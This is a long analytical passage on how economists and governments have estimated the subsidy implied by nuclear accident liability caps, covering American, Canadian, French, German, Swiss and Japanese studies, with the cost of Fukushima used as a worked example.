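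The Congressional Budget Office may have reported a lifetime cost as a yearly one. The two figures differ by a factor of exactly 40, and the office assumes that a plant operates for 40 years, so expected damage of $15,000 a year comes to $600,000 over a plant's life. This explanation is a guess from the size of the gap, and the box plainly describes $600,000 as damages per year. Alternatively, the $600,000 may be right and the frequency or the damage misprinted.

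The printed frequency fits the Surry data better than the implied one. In those data, a fire that kills more than 1,000 people happens at most once in a million years. The office values 1,000 deaths at $5 billion, so a $500 billion accident should be much rarer, unless injuries and property damage accounted for nearly all of the cost.

The 1990 study also allows a rough check by a different method. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that accidents of all sizes that begin inside the Surry plant would cause an average of five or six thousandths of a cancer death per reactor-year. At $5 million per death, this comes to between $25,000 and $31,000 a year. Including fires, injuries and property damage would raise the total, but it would have to rise about twentyfold to reach $600,000.

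The office's main conclusion holds whether or not the $15,000 figure is correct. If it is, the subsidy is even smaller than the office thought, and the office's tenfold test allows for a 400-fold error.

### What the risk studies leave out

Both source studies were old by 2008, and the 1982 one did not model Limerick's own equipment. The Sandia National Laboratories study was meant to support general siting rules, so it used a standard set of releases that the commission's staff had drawn up for typical reactors. Only the site was specific to Limerick. Combining Limerick's damages with Surry's frequencies assumes that deaths, injuries and property damage would occur in similar proportions at both places. But injuries per death depend on how far away people live and how fast they can leave, and property damage depends on what stands downwind. The resulting bias could go in either direction.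 The office could have taken some of these figures from the 1990 program, because the commission's contractors had calculated offsite costs as part of it, according to a later report on valuing radiation doses (Nuclear Regulatory Commission).

Including the missing events would more clearly raise the estimate. The office's calculation covers accidents that start with faulty equipment, human error or fire, so it omits sabotage and earthquakes. The office lists earthquakes among the external causes of accidents, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not publish the seismic risk to the public in its 1990 summary. The commission did estimate how often an earthquake would damage the core at Surry. This was about ten times as likely as core damage from fire under one set of hazard estimates, and about twice as likely under another.

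Events with a shared cause are especially hard for this method because it multiplies probabilities together. If two backup generators each fail 3 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail about once in 1,100 attempts. If a flood or a maintenance mistake also disables both once in 100 attempts, they fail together more than ten times as often. The 1990 analysts knew this and cited a procedure for treating common-cause failures within a plant. But they studied Surry Unit 1 as a single reactor, although an earthquake or flood can damage neighboring reactors together and block evacuation roads. The 1990 study also considered only reactors running at full power, and the commission later began separate work on accidents at Surry during shutdown.

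Omissions like these matter a great deal for a frequency as low as three in 100 million, which is less than a third of the level at which the commission advised caution. Economists who start from the actual accident record use much higher frequencies.

The office also left out any risk load. It defined the subsidy as the difference between two insurance premiums but calculated only the expected damage, which is the fair premium. If, as in the earlier example, investors want 0.1 percent a year on the money they put up, beyond the expected loss, backing $490 billion of cover would cost $490 million a year, or $5.2 million for each of 94 reactors. Adding this to the office's $600,000 estimate gives $5.8 million, almost as much as the tenfold margin allows, and a higher charge for capital would exceed that margin.

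### What the estimate was for

The office anticipated some of this criticism in a footnote, where it explained that it wanted to see how sensitive levelized costs were to the liability limit and that the result "should not be interpreted as a precise estimate" of the expected cost of liability. People who quote $600,000 as the official value of the subsidy are therefore using it in a way the office ruled out.

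A rough estimate was enough for the office's purpose because a subsidy worth 0.1 percent, or even 1 percent, of a reactor's cost would not change which kind of plant a utility should build. New reactors cost about 30 percent more than competing plants, and the main tax credit of 2005 lowered their cost by almost 15 percent. The liability cap would have to be worth about $90 million per reactor-year to match that credit.

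The claim that the subsidy is below 1 percent is still open to challenge despite the footnote, because it is a claim about the subsidy's size. It holds if insurers charge nothing for bearing the risk and a $500 billion accident happens less than about once in 80,000 reactor-years, or about once in 870 years for a fleet of 94 reactors. The risk studies estimate that such accidents are far rarer than that, which leaves a wide margin of safety if the studies are right. But a reader who thinks they miss the most important causes has no reason to accept the 1 percent limit, because the tenfold test uses an arbitrary multiple that is not based on any estimate of the missing causes.

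### Later studies by the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's calculations suggest that deaths alone would cost far less than $500 billion at a site like Surry. Its *Mean Consequences for Surry Population Density for 0 to 100 Miles* (2000) lists average results for several releases, most of them calculated with 99.5 percent of people within 10 miles evacuated. The model gives about 2,090 cancer deaths for the release from the 1990 study, and 11,700 cancer deaths and 106 early deaths for the most severe release. At $5 million each, these deaths would cost between $10 billion and $59 billion.

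The figures are averages and stop at 100 miles, so an accident in unfavorable weather could be worse. The commission also produced them while studying accidents in spent-fuel pools at closed plants, where the mix of radioactive material differs from that in a running reactor. Even so, they suggest that most of the office's $500 billion comes from injuries and property damage, the two items it took from Limerick, or from an accident much more extreme than the average.

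The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later studied Surry again, along with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, in its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses. It describes the results as more realistic than those of past analyses because the new models included current emergency plans and the measures operators would take to limit an accident. According to *Low risk from major accident consequences*, an article from the industry news service World Nuclear News, the accidents studied would cause essentially no immediate deaths. The added risk of fatal cancer was thousands of times lower than the commission's safety goal, even assuming that any dose of radiation does some harm.

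These findings would lower the office's estimate, which relied on older, larger estimates of radioactive releases. It is hard to tell by how much, because the project examined selected accidents at two plants and did not add up every possible sequence, so it gives no new total frequency to replace the old one. The project was also nearly complete when three reactors failed at Fukushima in March 2011, so most of its work could not draw on the lessons of several reactors failing at one site.

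An accident that causes few cancers can also be expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts abandoned land and buildings, decontamination, evacuation, relocation and destroyed food as offsite property losses. Evacuating a region quickly and keeping people away for years reduces deaths but adds to several of these costs. A study that reports only health effects can therefore show a large improvement in safety even when damage above the cap falls by much less. The office did not publish how much of its $500 billion figure was for harm to people and how much was for property, so the health results cannot be used to calculate a corrected subsidy.

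## Estimates for Canada and Europe

Canada and several European countries capped liability far below the post-1988 American level. A 1970 law limited a Canadian operator's liability to C$75 million, and the French operator's limit was €91 million when economists estimated its subsidy. With limits this low, nearly all the cost of a severe accident falls on other people. Estimates of the subsidy therefore depend mostly on how often such accidents happen and how much damage they do, and only slightly on the exact cap.

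### Canada's C$75 million cap

Heyes and Heyes (2000), in *An empirical analysis of the Nuclear Liability Act (1970) in Canada*, applied the premium method to a reactor at Darlington, Ontario. The same two economists had corrected the American estimate in 1998, so they interpreted the insurance contract correctly. Heyes and Liston-Heyes report in their later summary that C$75 million of cover cost C$125,000 per reactor in 1995. They deducted 30 percent for the insurer's overheads and profit and treated the remaining C$87,500 as expected claims. They then substituted C$75 million and C$87,500 for the $160 million and $0.28 million in the corrected American equation.

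The American study used a single worst case from the regulator, but Canada had no agreed figure. Estimates of the yearly chance of the most severe accident at this type of reactor ran from 0.85 to 11 in a million, and the highest was meant as a lower bound. Damage estimates ran from C$1 billion to C$100 billion. Heyes and Heyes therefore combined two probabilities (one in a million and one in 100,000) with five damage levels and fitted a separate curve to each of the ten pairs.

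The subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor-year, or 0.01 to 3.58 Canadian cents per kWh. For a C$10 billion accident, it was C$14.7 million at the lower probability and C$16.3 million at the higher one (0.25 and 0.29 cents per kWh). The subsidy exceeded one cent per kWh only for the C$40 billion and C$100 billion accidents. These figures include the insurer's 30 percent. The economists concluded that nuclear power compared well with its competitors, because a 1992 study had estimated the environmental cost of existing coal plants in Ontario at 3.5 cents per kWh and that of efficient gas plants at 1.4 cents.

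Making the worst accident ten times as likely raises the subsidy by only about a tenth, which is odd. The bound that ruled out Dubin and Rothwell's figures shows that something is wrong here too. With the Canadian numbers, accidents that exhaust the policy can happen at most once in 857 reactor-years. Multiplying that frequency by the worst-case damage above the cap gives the largest uncovered loss that fits the premium. The next table compares this limit with the published results for a worst case that happens once in 100,000 years, all in millions of Canadian dollars per reactor-year and without the 30 percent.

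| Worst-case damage | Limit set by the premium | Published uncovered loss | Refitted uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| C$10 billion | 11.6 | 11.4 | 0.28 |
| C$100 billion | 116.6 | 145.7 | 2.2 |

The published figures are almost at the limit in the first two rows and above it in the third. The fitted curves imply that nearly every accident that exhausts the policy is a worst-case accident, although the worst case is very rare in the scenarios. The Canadian study used the same functional form and fitting rule as the two American papers, so it probably also left out the factor that Horst found missing from them. The estimates in the last column include that factor and use a curve fitted to both the premium and the expert scenario, with any accident worse than the worst case counted as the worst case.

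With the 30 percent added back and the annual output of about 5.8 billion kWh implied by the published conversions, the highest refitted figure is about 0.05 cents per kWh, compared with the published 3.58 cents. The refitted curves also respond to the accident probability as expected. For the C$10 billion accident, the uncovered loss falls from C$280,000 to about C$58,000 when the worst case becomes one-tenth as likely.

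Canada replaced the 1970 law with the *Nuclear Liability and Compensation Act* (2015). The current limit for the new reactor planned at Darlington is C$600,000 per megawatt of heat output plus C$60 million, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Nuclear Liability Compensation Act*. At the expected 870 megawatts, this comes to C$582 million, nearly eight times the old cap. On the refitted curves, raising the cap that far lowers the uncovered loss by 28 percent if the worst accident costs C$10 billion, but by only 6 percent if it costs C$100 billion.

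### The Canadian court case

Plaintiffs including the City of Toronto challenged the cap on constitutional grounds in the 1990s and eventually lost. They argued that the subsidy favored nuclear power over other fuels and weakened the incentive to run reactors safely. According to Heyes and Heyes, one estimate of its value made during the litigation was as high as 12 to 16 cents per kWh. They wrote their study partly in response.

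That range is very hard to believe as an expected loss. For a reactor generating 5.8 billion kWh a year, 12 cents per kWh is about C$700 million a year. Even if every accident did C$100 billion of damage, each reactor would need to have one about every 140 years, which means one every seven or eight years across Ontario's 19 reactors.

Ralph Winter, an economist at the University of Toronto, testified as an expert on the liability limit. Asked about the size of the subsidy, he said that he and his co-author had not estimated it for Canada, and he cited Dubin and Rothwell's American figure of $22 million per reactor-year. Heyes printed the exchange in Regulation to show how few estimates were available.

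The borrowed figure did not fit the Canadian law because Dubin and Rothwell had calculated it for a cap of about $7 billion, roughly a hundred times Canada's. Their $60 million figure, for the old $560 million cap, would have been a closer match, though later work found errors in both. Winter also told the court that $22 million a year was equivalent to about half the capital cost of a reactor. Over 40 years the payments total $880 million, but at 5 percent interest they are worth only about $380 million when the plant opens, so the claim holds only for a very cheap reactor or if one ignores interest.

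In his testimony on safety, Winter cited a memo from the utility, Ontario Hydro, as evidence that it had some discretion over safety spending even under regulation and looked for cheaper alternatives. Under cross-examination he agreed that published accident probabilities presumably reflect current standards of care. If removing the cap made operators more careful, accidents would become rarer, and any estimate based on today's probabilities would overstate the operator's cost of full insurance.

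The industry regarded the cap as valuable. A vice-president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that his company would not have built its Point Lepreau plant without the cap, as Heyes and Liston-Heyes note. We can infer little about expected losses from his statement, since a company may refuse even a tiny risk of bankruptcy.

### France and the chance of a core melt

In France, the Paris Convention of 1960 makes the operator liable up to a fixed sum, and the Brussels Convention of 1963 adds public money above it. Faure and Fiore (2009), in *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy*, describe the three layers then in force, which totalled €381 million, with €91 million from the operator, €140 million from the French state and €150 million from the other treaty countries. The operator, EDF, covered about a third of its share with insurance and the rest from its own financial provisions.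 A 2004 protocol raised the layers to €700 million, €500 million and €300 million, but it took effect only in January 2022.

The operator pays nothing for the state's layer of coverage, whereas American reactor owners pay for theirs. Faure and Fiore count the state's €140 million as part of the subsidy, because the operator would otherwise have to insure that damage too.

Their figures come from earlier work by Karine Fiore, who fitted a curve as Dubin and Rothwell did but calculated the worst-case probability in two steps. She assumed that the yearly chance of a reactor's core melting was one in 10,000, one in 100,000 or one in a million, then multiplied it by 0.19, the share of core melts that engineering studies expect to cause a major release. In the other 81 percent, the containment holds back nearly all the radioactive material, and the damage stays below €500 million. At the highest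 melt frequency, a major accident therefore happens about once in 53,000 reactor-years. Fiore combined each probability with worst-case damage of €10 billion, €40 billion, €70 billion or €100 billion.

She also assumed that 5 or 10 percent of an insurance premium pays for the insurer's aversion to risk. The higher share slightly lowers her estimates, presumably because less of the observed premium then represents expected claims. The table shows the highest, a middle and a low case, all with the 5 percent share. The conversion uses Faure and Fiore's figure of 7 billion kWh a year for a French reactor's output.

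| Core melt and worst-case damage | Subsidy with €91 million cap | Subsidy with €700 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000; €100 billion | €3.3 million (0.047 cents per kWh) | €2.8 million (0.040 cents) |
| 1 in 100,000; €40 billion | €0.61 million (0.009 cents) | €0.32 million (0.005 cents) |
| 1 in 1,000,000; €10 billion | €0.15 million (0.002 cents) | €0.02 million (0.0003 cents) |

Faure and Fiore call the subsidy high, and in the top case it equals about 11 percent of EDF's average annual profit in the early 2000s. They also conclude that full insurance would hardly change the price of nuclear electricity, which then cost about 3 cents per kWh to produce. Both conclusions are correct because 0.047 cents is about 1.6 percent of 3 cents and EDF's profit margin was thin.

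The bottom row has a problem like the Canadian one, because most of its estimate comes from medium-sized accidents that the curve implies but the model does not include. Raising the cap from €91 million to €700 million makes the operator responsible for at most €609 million more per accident, so the subsidy can fall by €130,000 a year only if accidents costing more than €91 million happen at least once in about 5,000 reactor-years. Yet this row assumes that the core melts only once in a million years. A €10 billion accident at the assumed probability adds only about €1,900 a year. The top row is less affected, because a €100 billion accident once in 53,000 years accounts for €1.9 million of its €3.3 million.

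The model also leaves out some of the most important causes of accidents. A footnote excludes human error, natural disasters and hostile acts, on the ground that they can't be foreseen and so can't be given a probability. However, the risk studies behind the Congressional Budget Office's estimate did include human error. Operators' mistakes contributed to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and two years after the article appeared, a tsunami caused the one at Fukushima. Fiore's highest melt frequency may be high enough to make up for these omissions, but the middle and low ones are not.

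### Germany and the cost of saving for a catastrophe

German law did not limit an operator's liability. It required operators to prove they had €2.5 billion in financial security, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Liability for nuclear facilities*. Above that sum, victims depended on the company's own assets, and no company had enough to pay for a disaster. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Its liability is implicitly capped at the value of its assets, even where the law sets no cap.

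Weeks after the Fukushima accident, the insurance research firm Versicherungsforen Leipzig published *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks* (Günther, Karau et al., 2011), which contains by far the largest estimate in this literature. The firm put the average sum an insurer would have to cover at €6,090 billion, more than twice Germany's annual economic output at the time, and concluded that full insurance would add €0.139 to €67.30 to the price of a kWh. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, commissioned the work.

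The very wide range has little to do with disagreement about accidents. It comes from how many years the operator has to build up the €6,090 billion, and from how many reactors share the cost. The published numbers match a simple savings plan that earns 2 percent interest. If the operator pays the same amount A every year for n years, the fund reaches

A × (1.02^n − 1) / 0.02

For n = 100 the multiplier is 312, so the yearly payment A is €19.5 billion, which matches the study. For n = 10 the multiplier is only 10.9 and A is €556 billion. The table gives the cost per kWh in euros. One column assumes that a single reactor generating about 8.3 billion kWh a year pays for the whole fund, and the other assumes that the 17 reactors Germany had at the time share the cost.

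| Years to build the fund | Yearly payment | Per kWh, one reactor pays | Per kWh, 17 reactors share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €306 | less than €0.0000001 | less than €0.0000001 |
| 100 | €19.5 billion | €2.36 | €0.139 |
| 40 | €101 billion | €12.20 | €0.72 |
| 10 | €556 billion | €67.30 | €3.96 |

The study gives the yearly payments for periods of 100 and 1,000 years and the prices for 10 and 100 years. The other figures are calculated with the formula. Günther and colleagues did not present 1,000 years as a realistic plan, and they considered even 100 years too long because a reactor normally runs for 25 to 40 years. A shorter period requires a higher yearly payment, and the choice of period accounts for most of the increase from 14 cents to €67.

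The Leipzig method is a poor model of an insurance premium because it works like a savings plan. A premium is roughly the expected loss plus a risk load, but under this method the operator saves the entire cost of a disaster, however unlikely it is. The fund would also fail to provide the cover being priced. After five years of payments of €19.5 billion a year, it would hold about €101 billion, less than 2 percent of the sum needed. If no accident happened in 100 years, the €6,090 billion would remain as an asset.

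With long periods, the method instead understates the premium. If an accident happens once in 1,000 years on average, the fair premium is a thousandth of €6,090 billion, or €6.1 billion a year. The premium under the savings plan is only €306 a year, because the plan assumes that no accident happens until the fund is full.

Treating the same €6,090 billion as an ordinary insured loss gives a much smaller number. If one such accident happens every 100,000 reactor-years, the fair premium is €61 million per reactor-year, or about 0.7 cents per kWh. This is still far above the French estimates because the assumed damage is about 60 times the highest French figure. A risk load would raise the premium further. At the 0.1 percent a year used in the earlier examples, investors who put up €6,090 billion would want €6.1 billion annually, or more than 4 cents per kWh if spread over all 17 reactors.

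No insurance market could supply anything near that sum. Slides from the Nuclear Energy Agency (2013), prepared by insurers, outlined a possible European arrangement with €2.5 billion from insurance pools, mutual insurers and states, €2.5 billion from the utilities jointly and perhaps €10 billion from the wider market. The €15 billion total is a quarter of 1 percent of the Leipzig figure. *Increasing NTPL Capacity for the Future*, a later study for the European Commission, found that private insurers could take over at least some of the cost that a severe accident would leave to the state, once they had resolved their difficulties with the treaty terms.

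The economist Paul Welfens argued that adequate liability insurance would drive nuclear power out of the German market. Whether it would have depends on which of these calculations is used to define adequate coverage. A premium of 0.7 cents would noticeably raise costs, while one of €2.36 would be many times the wholesale price of electricity. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 for other reasons, so nobody tested the claim.

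*The external costs of nucleair power*, by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, estimates that the risk above the €700 million of compulsory insurance costs society several million euros a year per plant. For a reactor producing 8 billion kWh a year, that is a few hundredths of a cent per kWh, close to the French estimates. Allowing for people's aversion to large disasters can make the cost dozens of times higher, which would bring it to around a cent or more per kWh.

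### What Swiss residents would pay

To measure that aversion, Schneider and Zweifel (2004), in *How Much Internalization of Nuclear Risk Through Liability Insurance?*, surveyed 391 residents of German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2001. At the time, Swiss operators had to carry CHF 0.7 billion (about US$0.47 billion) of liability insurance.

The interviewers asked each person to make 14 choices between today's electricity and an alternative. They did not ask directly what people would pay for more cover, because people rarely think about such questions and tend to give unrealistic answers. The alternatives varied in price (up to 60 percent higher), the number of blackouts, whether nuclear waste remained an unsolved problem, the largest damage an accident could do (up to CHF 200 billion) and the share of that damage covered by insurance (from 1 to 100 percent). If a person accepts a 10 percent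 higher bill for 20 percent cover but refuses a 30 percent higher bill, the added cover is worth roughly 10 to 30 percent of their current bill to them.

Schneider and Zweifel used about 4,100 of these choices to estimate how satisfaction, U, depends on each feature. The willingness to pay for a little more cover is then the ratio of two effects:

willingness to pay = (∂U / ∂cover) / (∂U / ∂income)

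Schneider and Zweifel estimate that their median respondent would pay 0.14 US cents per kWh for one more percentage point of cover, starting from 1 percent. If the largest possible accident costs CHF 200 billion, a percentage point is CHF 2 billion. The amount people would pay for each further point falls as cover rises and is close to zero near full cover. People would pay an estimated 0.40 cents per kWh to raise the insurance from CHF 0.7 billion to CHF 4 billion. A companion study, which fitted a log-logistic curve to accident losses, estimated that this extra insurance would cost 0.008 cents per kWh. Because people would pay about 50 times that cost, Schneider and Zweifel think Switzerland would gain from requiring more cover.

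The 0.008 cents is based on the insurer's expected claims, like the fair premium in the earlier estimates, while the 0.40 cents is what the public would pay for the cover. People who dislike risk will pay more than the expected loss for insurance.

However, ordinary risk aversion can explain only part of a fifty-fold gap. A household with $400,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance each year of losing $300,000 has an expected annual loss of $3. If its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, as economists often assume, it would pay at most about $5.50 a year for full insurance. Stronger risk aversion raises this figure, but something else probably contributes to the survey result.

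People's beliefs about the probability of an accident may be part of the explanation. The scenarios gave the size of an accident but not its probability, because experts disagree about it. The interviewers showed respondents the experts' average estimate and asked for their own. About 72 percent thought a severe accident was more likely than the experts did. These respondents were willing to pay more for cover, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Concern for strangers may also be part of the explanation. In a preliminary survey of about 500 people, compensation for victims scored 8.8 out of 10 in importance, ahead of the price of electricity at 7.7.

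The 0.40-cent estimate may be unreliable. About 20 percent of respondents had difficulty with the questions, and 73 percent said one feature mattered most to them, so they may not have weighed cover against price at all. Willingness to pay was negative among the most educated, who made up 8 percent of the sample. Schneider and Zweifel's model correctly predicted roughly 70 percent of the choices they had set aside for testing, compared with the 47 percent they calculated for random guessing. But respondents picked the alternative in 63 percent of cases, so always guessing "alternative" would have done almost as well.

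The values also become very large when added up. Schneider and Zweifel's results for a 42-year-old woman with an income of $24,000 and a yearly electricity bill of $530 imply that she would pay about 7 cents more per kWh to go from no cover to full cover of a CHF 200 billion accident, when electricity cost 11 cents. If such an accident happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected loss would be less than 0.02 cents per kWh. Few households would probably vote for a bill nearly two-thirds higher, and the survey respondents did not actually have to pay it.

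Schneider and Zweifel (2013) later studied how willingness to pay for cover varies with distance from a reactor. It tended to rise with distance among people worried about accidents, perhaps because the most worried had already moved away, and to fall among the less worried. A national average therefore mixes groups with quite different views.

### Governments that charge for their cover

Some governments sell the upper layer of cover and must price a risk that private insurers decline. Switzerland charges its operators a federal premium, and *Berechnung der Bundesprämie im Entwurf der Kernenergiehaftpflichtverordnung* (Schmeiser and Gatzert, 2009) examines models for calculating it. The British government agreed to cover injury claims made between 10 and 30 years after an accident, which the revised Paris Convention allows and insurers were unwilling to take on. According to a ministerial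 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, it bases the charge to operators on the risk, the likely cost of claims, and the type and number of sites.

A charge of this kind removes the subsidy only if it is high enough. INDECS's *Nuclear Liabilities Risk Pricing* (2011), a report for the British energy department, suggested that the government might reinsure private insurers rather than deal with operators directly, with the aim that insurers would eventually take over the risk. Price was the main difficulty, because private firms have no reason to enter a market where the state sells the same cover for less.

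When total cover stood at €1,320 million, the Swiss energy office, the Bundesamt für Energie, commissioned a method for pricing damage that occurs even though radiation stays within the legal limits. The method assumes that private insurers had been covering this risk without knowing it and had therefore not charged properly for it. If that is right, the premiums that Heyes and Heyes, Fiore and others used as evidence of insurers' beliefs could not have reflected every risk in the policy.

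## Estimates from the cost and frequency of past accidents

Economists can start from past accidents instead of relying on insurers' premiums or engineers' models. The simplest method divides the total cost of the accidents by the electricity generated. The result is the charge per kWh that would have exactly covered the damage.

In 2011, Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, divided the cost of the Fukushima accident by the electricity Japanese reactors had generated between 1980 and 2009, about 6,650 billion kWh. Japan's parliament had just put the equivalent of $26 billion into a fund to compensate victims, or 0.39 cents per kWh. The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private think tank in Tokyo, had estimated the accident's whole cost at $246 billion, or 3.7 cents per kWh. Earth Track thought the center unlikely to exaggerate, because it gets much of its money from electric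 utilities, nearly all of which have nuclear plants.

The calculation leaves out electricity generated before 1980 and after 2009, which makes the charge slightly too high. Adding the 280 billion kWh generated in 2010 would lower it by 4 percent. Earth Track argued that the other errors were larger and made the charge too low, because a real insurer would want a profit and the $26 billion was only a first installment.

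The method multiplies an accident frequency by a loss, as the earlier estimates do, but the frequency is hidden. If N accidents costing D each happen in T reactor-years, and each reactor-year produces Q kWh, then

cost per kWh = (N × D) / (T × Q) = (N / T) × D / Q

N / T is the observed accident rate. Japan had about 1,500 reactor-years of experience when Fukushima happened, so Earth Track's figure is based on a rate of one such disaster per 1,500 reactor-years. The Congressional Budget Office had used engineering studies to estimate the probability of a $500 billion accident at three in 100 million.

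### The cost of Fukushima

In 2016 the Japanese government doubled its estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident to nearly 22 trillion yen, or about $190 billion (Yamaguchi, 2016, *Japan doubles cost estimate for Fukushima cleanup*). It added 1.9 trillion yen in late 2023. It had widened the criteria for compensation a year earlier, and it expected to pay more to the fishing industry after the plant began releasing treated water into the ocean (The Japan Times, 2023).

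The total is now 23.4 trillion yen, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *発電コスト検証ＷＧ【原子力】* (2024), a briefing for a government review of generation costs. Compensation accounts for 9.2 trillion yen, decommissioning the plant for 8.0 trillion, decontamination for 4.0 trillion and interim storage of contaminated soil and waste for 2.2 trillion. The total omits the final disposal of that soil and of the waste from removing melted fuel, because nobody can yet estimate those costs.

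The Japan Center for Economic Research's 2019 estimates are much higher, from 35 trillion to 81 trillion yen ($315 billion to $728 billion), as Komori reported in *Think tank puts cost to address nuke disaster up to 81 trillion*. The lowest is for entombing the plant in concrete and leaving the melted fuel inside. The Deccan Herald reported an estimate of 41 trillion yen if the contaminated water is diluted and released, as Japan has since chosen to do. The center's summary, *Accident Cleanup Costs Rising to 35-80 Trillion Yen in 40 Years*, attributes the rise in the top figure from nearly 70 trillion yen in 2017 to the growing volume of contaminated water.

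The table divides each estimate by 6,650 billion kWh. The 2011 rows use Earth Track's dollar figures, and the other rows use the 2019 exchange rate of about 111 yen to the dollar.

| Cost counted | Amount | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| First public payment, 2011 | $26 billion | 0.39 |
| Japan Center for Economic Research, 2011 | $246 billion | 3.7 |
| Government, 2024, offsite costs only | $139 billion (15.4 trillion yen) | 2.1 |
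| Government, 2024, all costs | $211 billion (23.4 trillion yen) | 3.2 |
| Japan Center for Economic Research, 2019, plant entombed | $315 billion (35 trillion yen) | 4.7 |
| Japan Center for Economic Research, 2019, water released | $369 billion (41 trillion yen) | 5.6 |
| Japan Center for Economic Research, 2019, highest | $728 billion (81 trillion yen) | 10.9 |

The exchange rate affects the dollar total almost as much as the revisions do. At 145 yen to the dollar, roughly the 2023 rate, the government's total falls from $211 billion to about $161 billion.

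The offsite row is the most relevant for valuing a liability cap. It excludes the 8 trillion yen for decommissioning, a figure that may be too low. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and NDF, the state body that supports it, say that spending to date and costs already foreseen come to about 5.4 trillion yen. In their joint business plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), preparations for large-scale removal of the melted fuel take another 12 to 15 years.

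Even the offsite costs are not all a subsidy, because TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities are supposed to repay the state. By 2022 the government had issued 13.5 trillion yen in bonds to support TEPCO, and about 8 trillion had not been repaid. Full repayment could take until 2064, according to an audit reported by RNA News. If the utilities repaid the 8 trillion in equal installments over 42 years without interest, the payments would be worth about 5.4 trillion yen in 2022 at a 2 percent interest rate. The state would lose the other 2.6 trillion, or about 0.4 yen per kWh of past generation. It would lose more if repayment failed. The state planned to recover the 4 trillion yen for decontamination by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, but NDF and TEPCO say they do not yet see how the share price could rise enough.

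### Japan, the world and the United States

Dividing accident costs by a different country's electricity output changes the result by a factor of thousands. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body, calculated in 2011 that five reactors worldwide had suffered severe accidents, a rate of 3.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, which implies about 14,300 reactor-years of operation. At Japan's average output per reactor, reactors would have generated about 63,000 billion kWh in that time.

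The worldwide cost of accidents also includes Chernobyl, where the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Estimation of Accident Risk Cost in Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) puts the damage at $20 billion to $320 billion. The American cost is the $71 million paid after Three Mile Island. American generation to date can be roughly approximated as forty years of output from the present fleet, about 30,000 billion kWh.

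| Record used | Offsite cost | Electricity generated | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $139 billion | 6,650 billion kWh | 2.1 |
| World | $159 billion to $459 billion | about 63,000 billion kWh | 0.25 to 0.7 |
| United States | $0.07 billion | about 30,000 billion kWh | 0.0002 |

The Japanese figure is about 9,000 times the American one. Neither is a good estimate of the risk at an American reactor. The American subsidy has been zero by this method, although a cap is valuable even in years without an accident.

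Starting from Japan biases the estimate upward, because Earth Track chose Japan after it had an accident. Suppose every reactor in the world faced the same risk of 2.1 severe accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, which is the commission's world rate when the three Fukushima reactors count as one event. In 1,500 reactor-years, a country would then have 0.32 accidents on average and a 27 percent chance of at least one. An analyst who looked only at countries that had had an accident would leave out the other 73 percent and find an average of about 1.17 accidents (0.32 / 0.27), so the measured rate would be 3.7 times the true one.

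With Fukushima counted as one event, Japan's accident rate is 6.7 per 10,000 reactor-years, or 3.2 times the world rate. Selection alone could account for a gap this large. Japan's earthquakes and tsunamis are a good reason to think its reactors face more risk, but one accident is too little evidence to tell whether they do.

The world rate is biased in the same way, but less, because people tend to calculate it just after an accident. Fukushima raised the count from two to three, and the rate by half. In the 15 years since then, around 400 reactors have added some 6,000 reactor-years without another severe accident, which brings the rate back down to about 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years.

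### The Japanese government's choice of accident rate

In the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Estimation of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Cost and Accident Risk Cost (Statement)* (2011), an expert subcommittee estimated the cost of accident risk for a new reactor. It assumed damage of about 5 trillion yen, including decommissioning, multiplied this by three accident rates, and divided the results by the output of a 1,200-megawatt plant.

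| Accident rate per reactor-year | Where the rate comes from | Yen per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Safety target of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 0.006 to 0.008 |
| 3.5 in 10,000 | World experience, five damaged reactors | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| 2 in 1,000 | Japanese experience, three damaged reactors | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The subcommittee members could not agree on which accident rate to use. Some wanted the safety target, because the calculation was for a plant not yet built. Others thought meeting the target should be a condition for running any reactor. A third group argued for Japan's own record of three severe accidents in 1,500 reactor-years, but opponents replied that this ignored the safety measures to be taken after Fukushima. According to the commission's data sheet, all the rates based on experience likewise represent the continued use of old reactors without improvements.

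Another, simpler problem with the highest figure is that it treats the three Fukushima reactors as separate accidents costing about 5 trillion yen each, or 15 trillion in total. On the same assumptions, the commission estimated the full cost of the actual disaster at just under 7 trillion yen. Counting the disaster as one accident gives a frequency of 6.7 per 10,000 reactor-years and lowers the accident cost to about 0.45 yen per kWh.

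The subcommittee reached nearly the same number with a second method, modeled on the American system of shared premiums. Japan's operators would together set aside 5 trillion yen over 40 years, which comes to 0.45 yen per kWh at their output of 280 billion kWh a year. If the damage were 10 trillion yen, the charge would be 0.89 yen per kWh. With 50 reactors, this is equivalent to paying for one disaster every 2,000 reactor-years.

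A government cost committee adopted this method in 2011, assuming damage of just under 6 trillion yen. It presented the result, 0.5 yen per kWh, as a lower bound, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. One objection to calling it a lower bound was that the money would remain unspent if no accident happened in 40 years.

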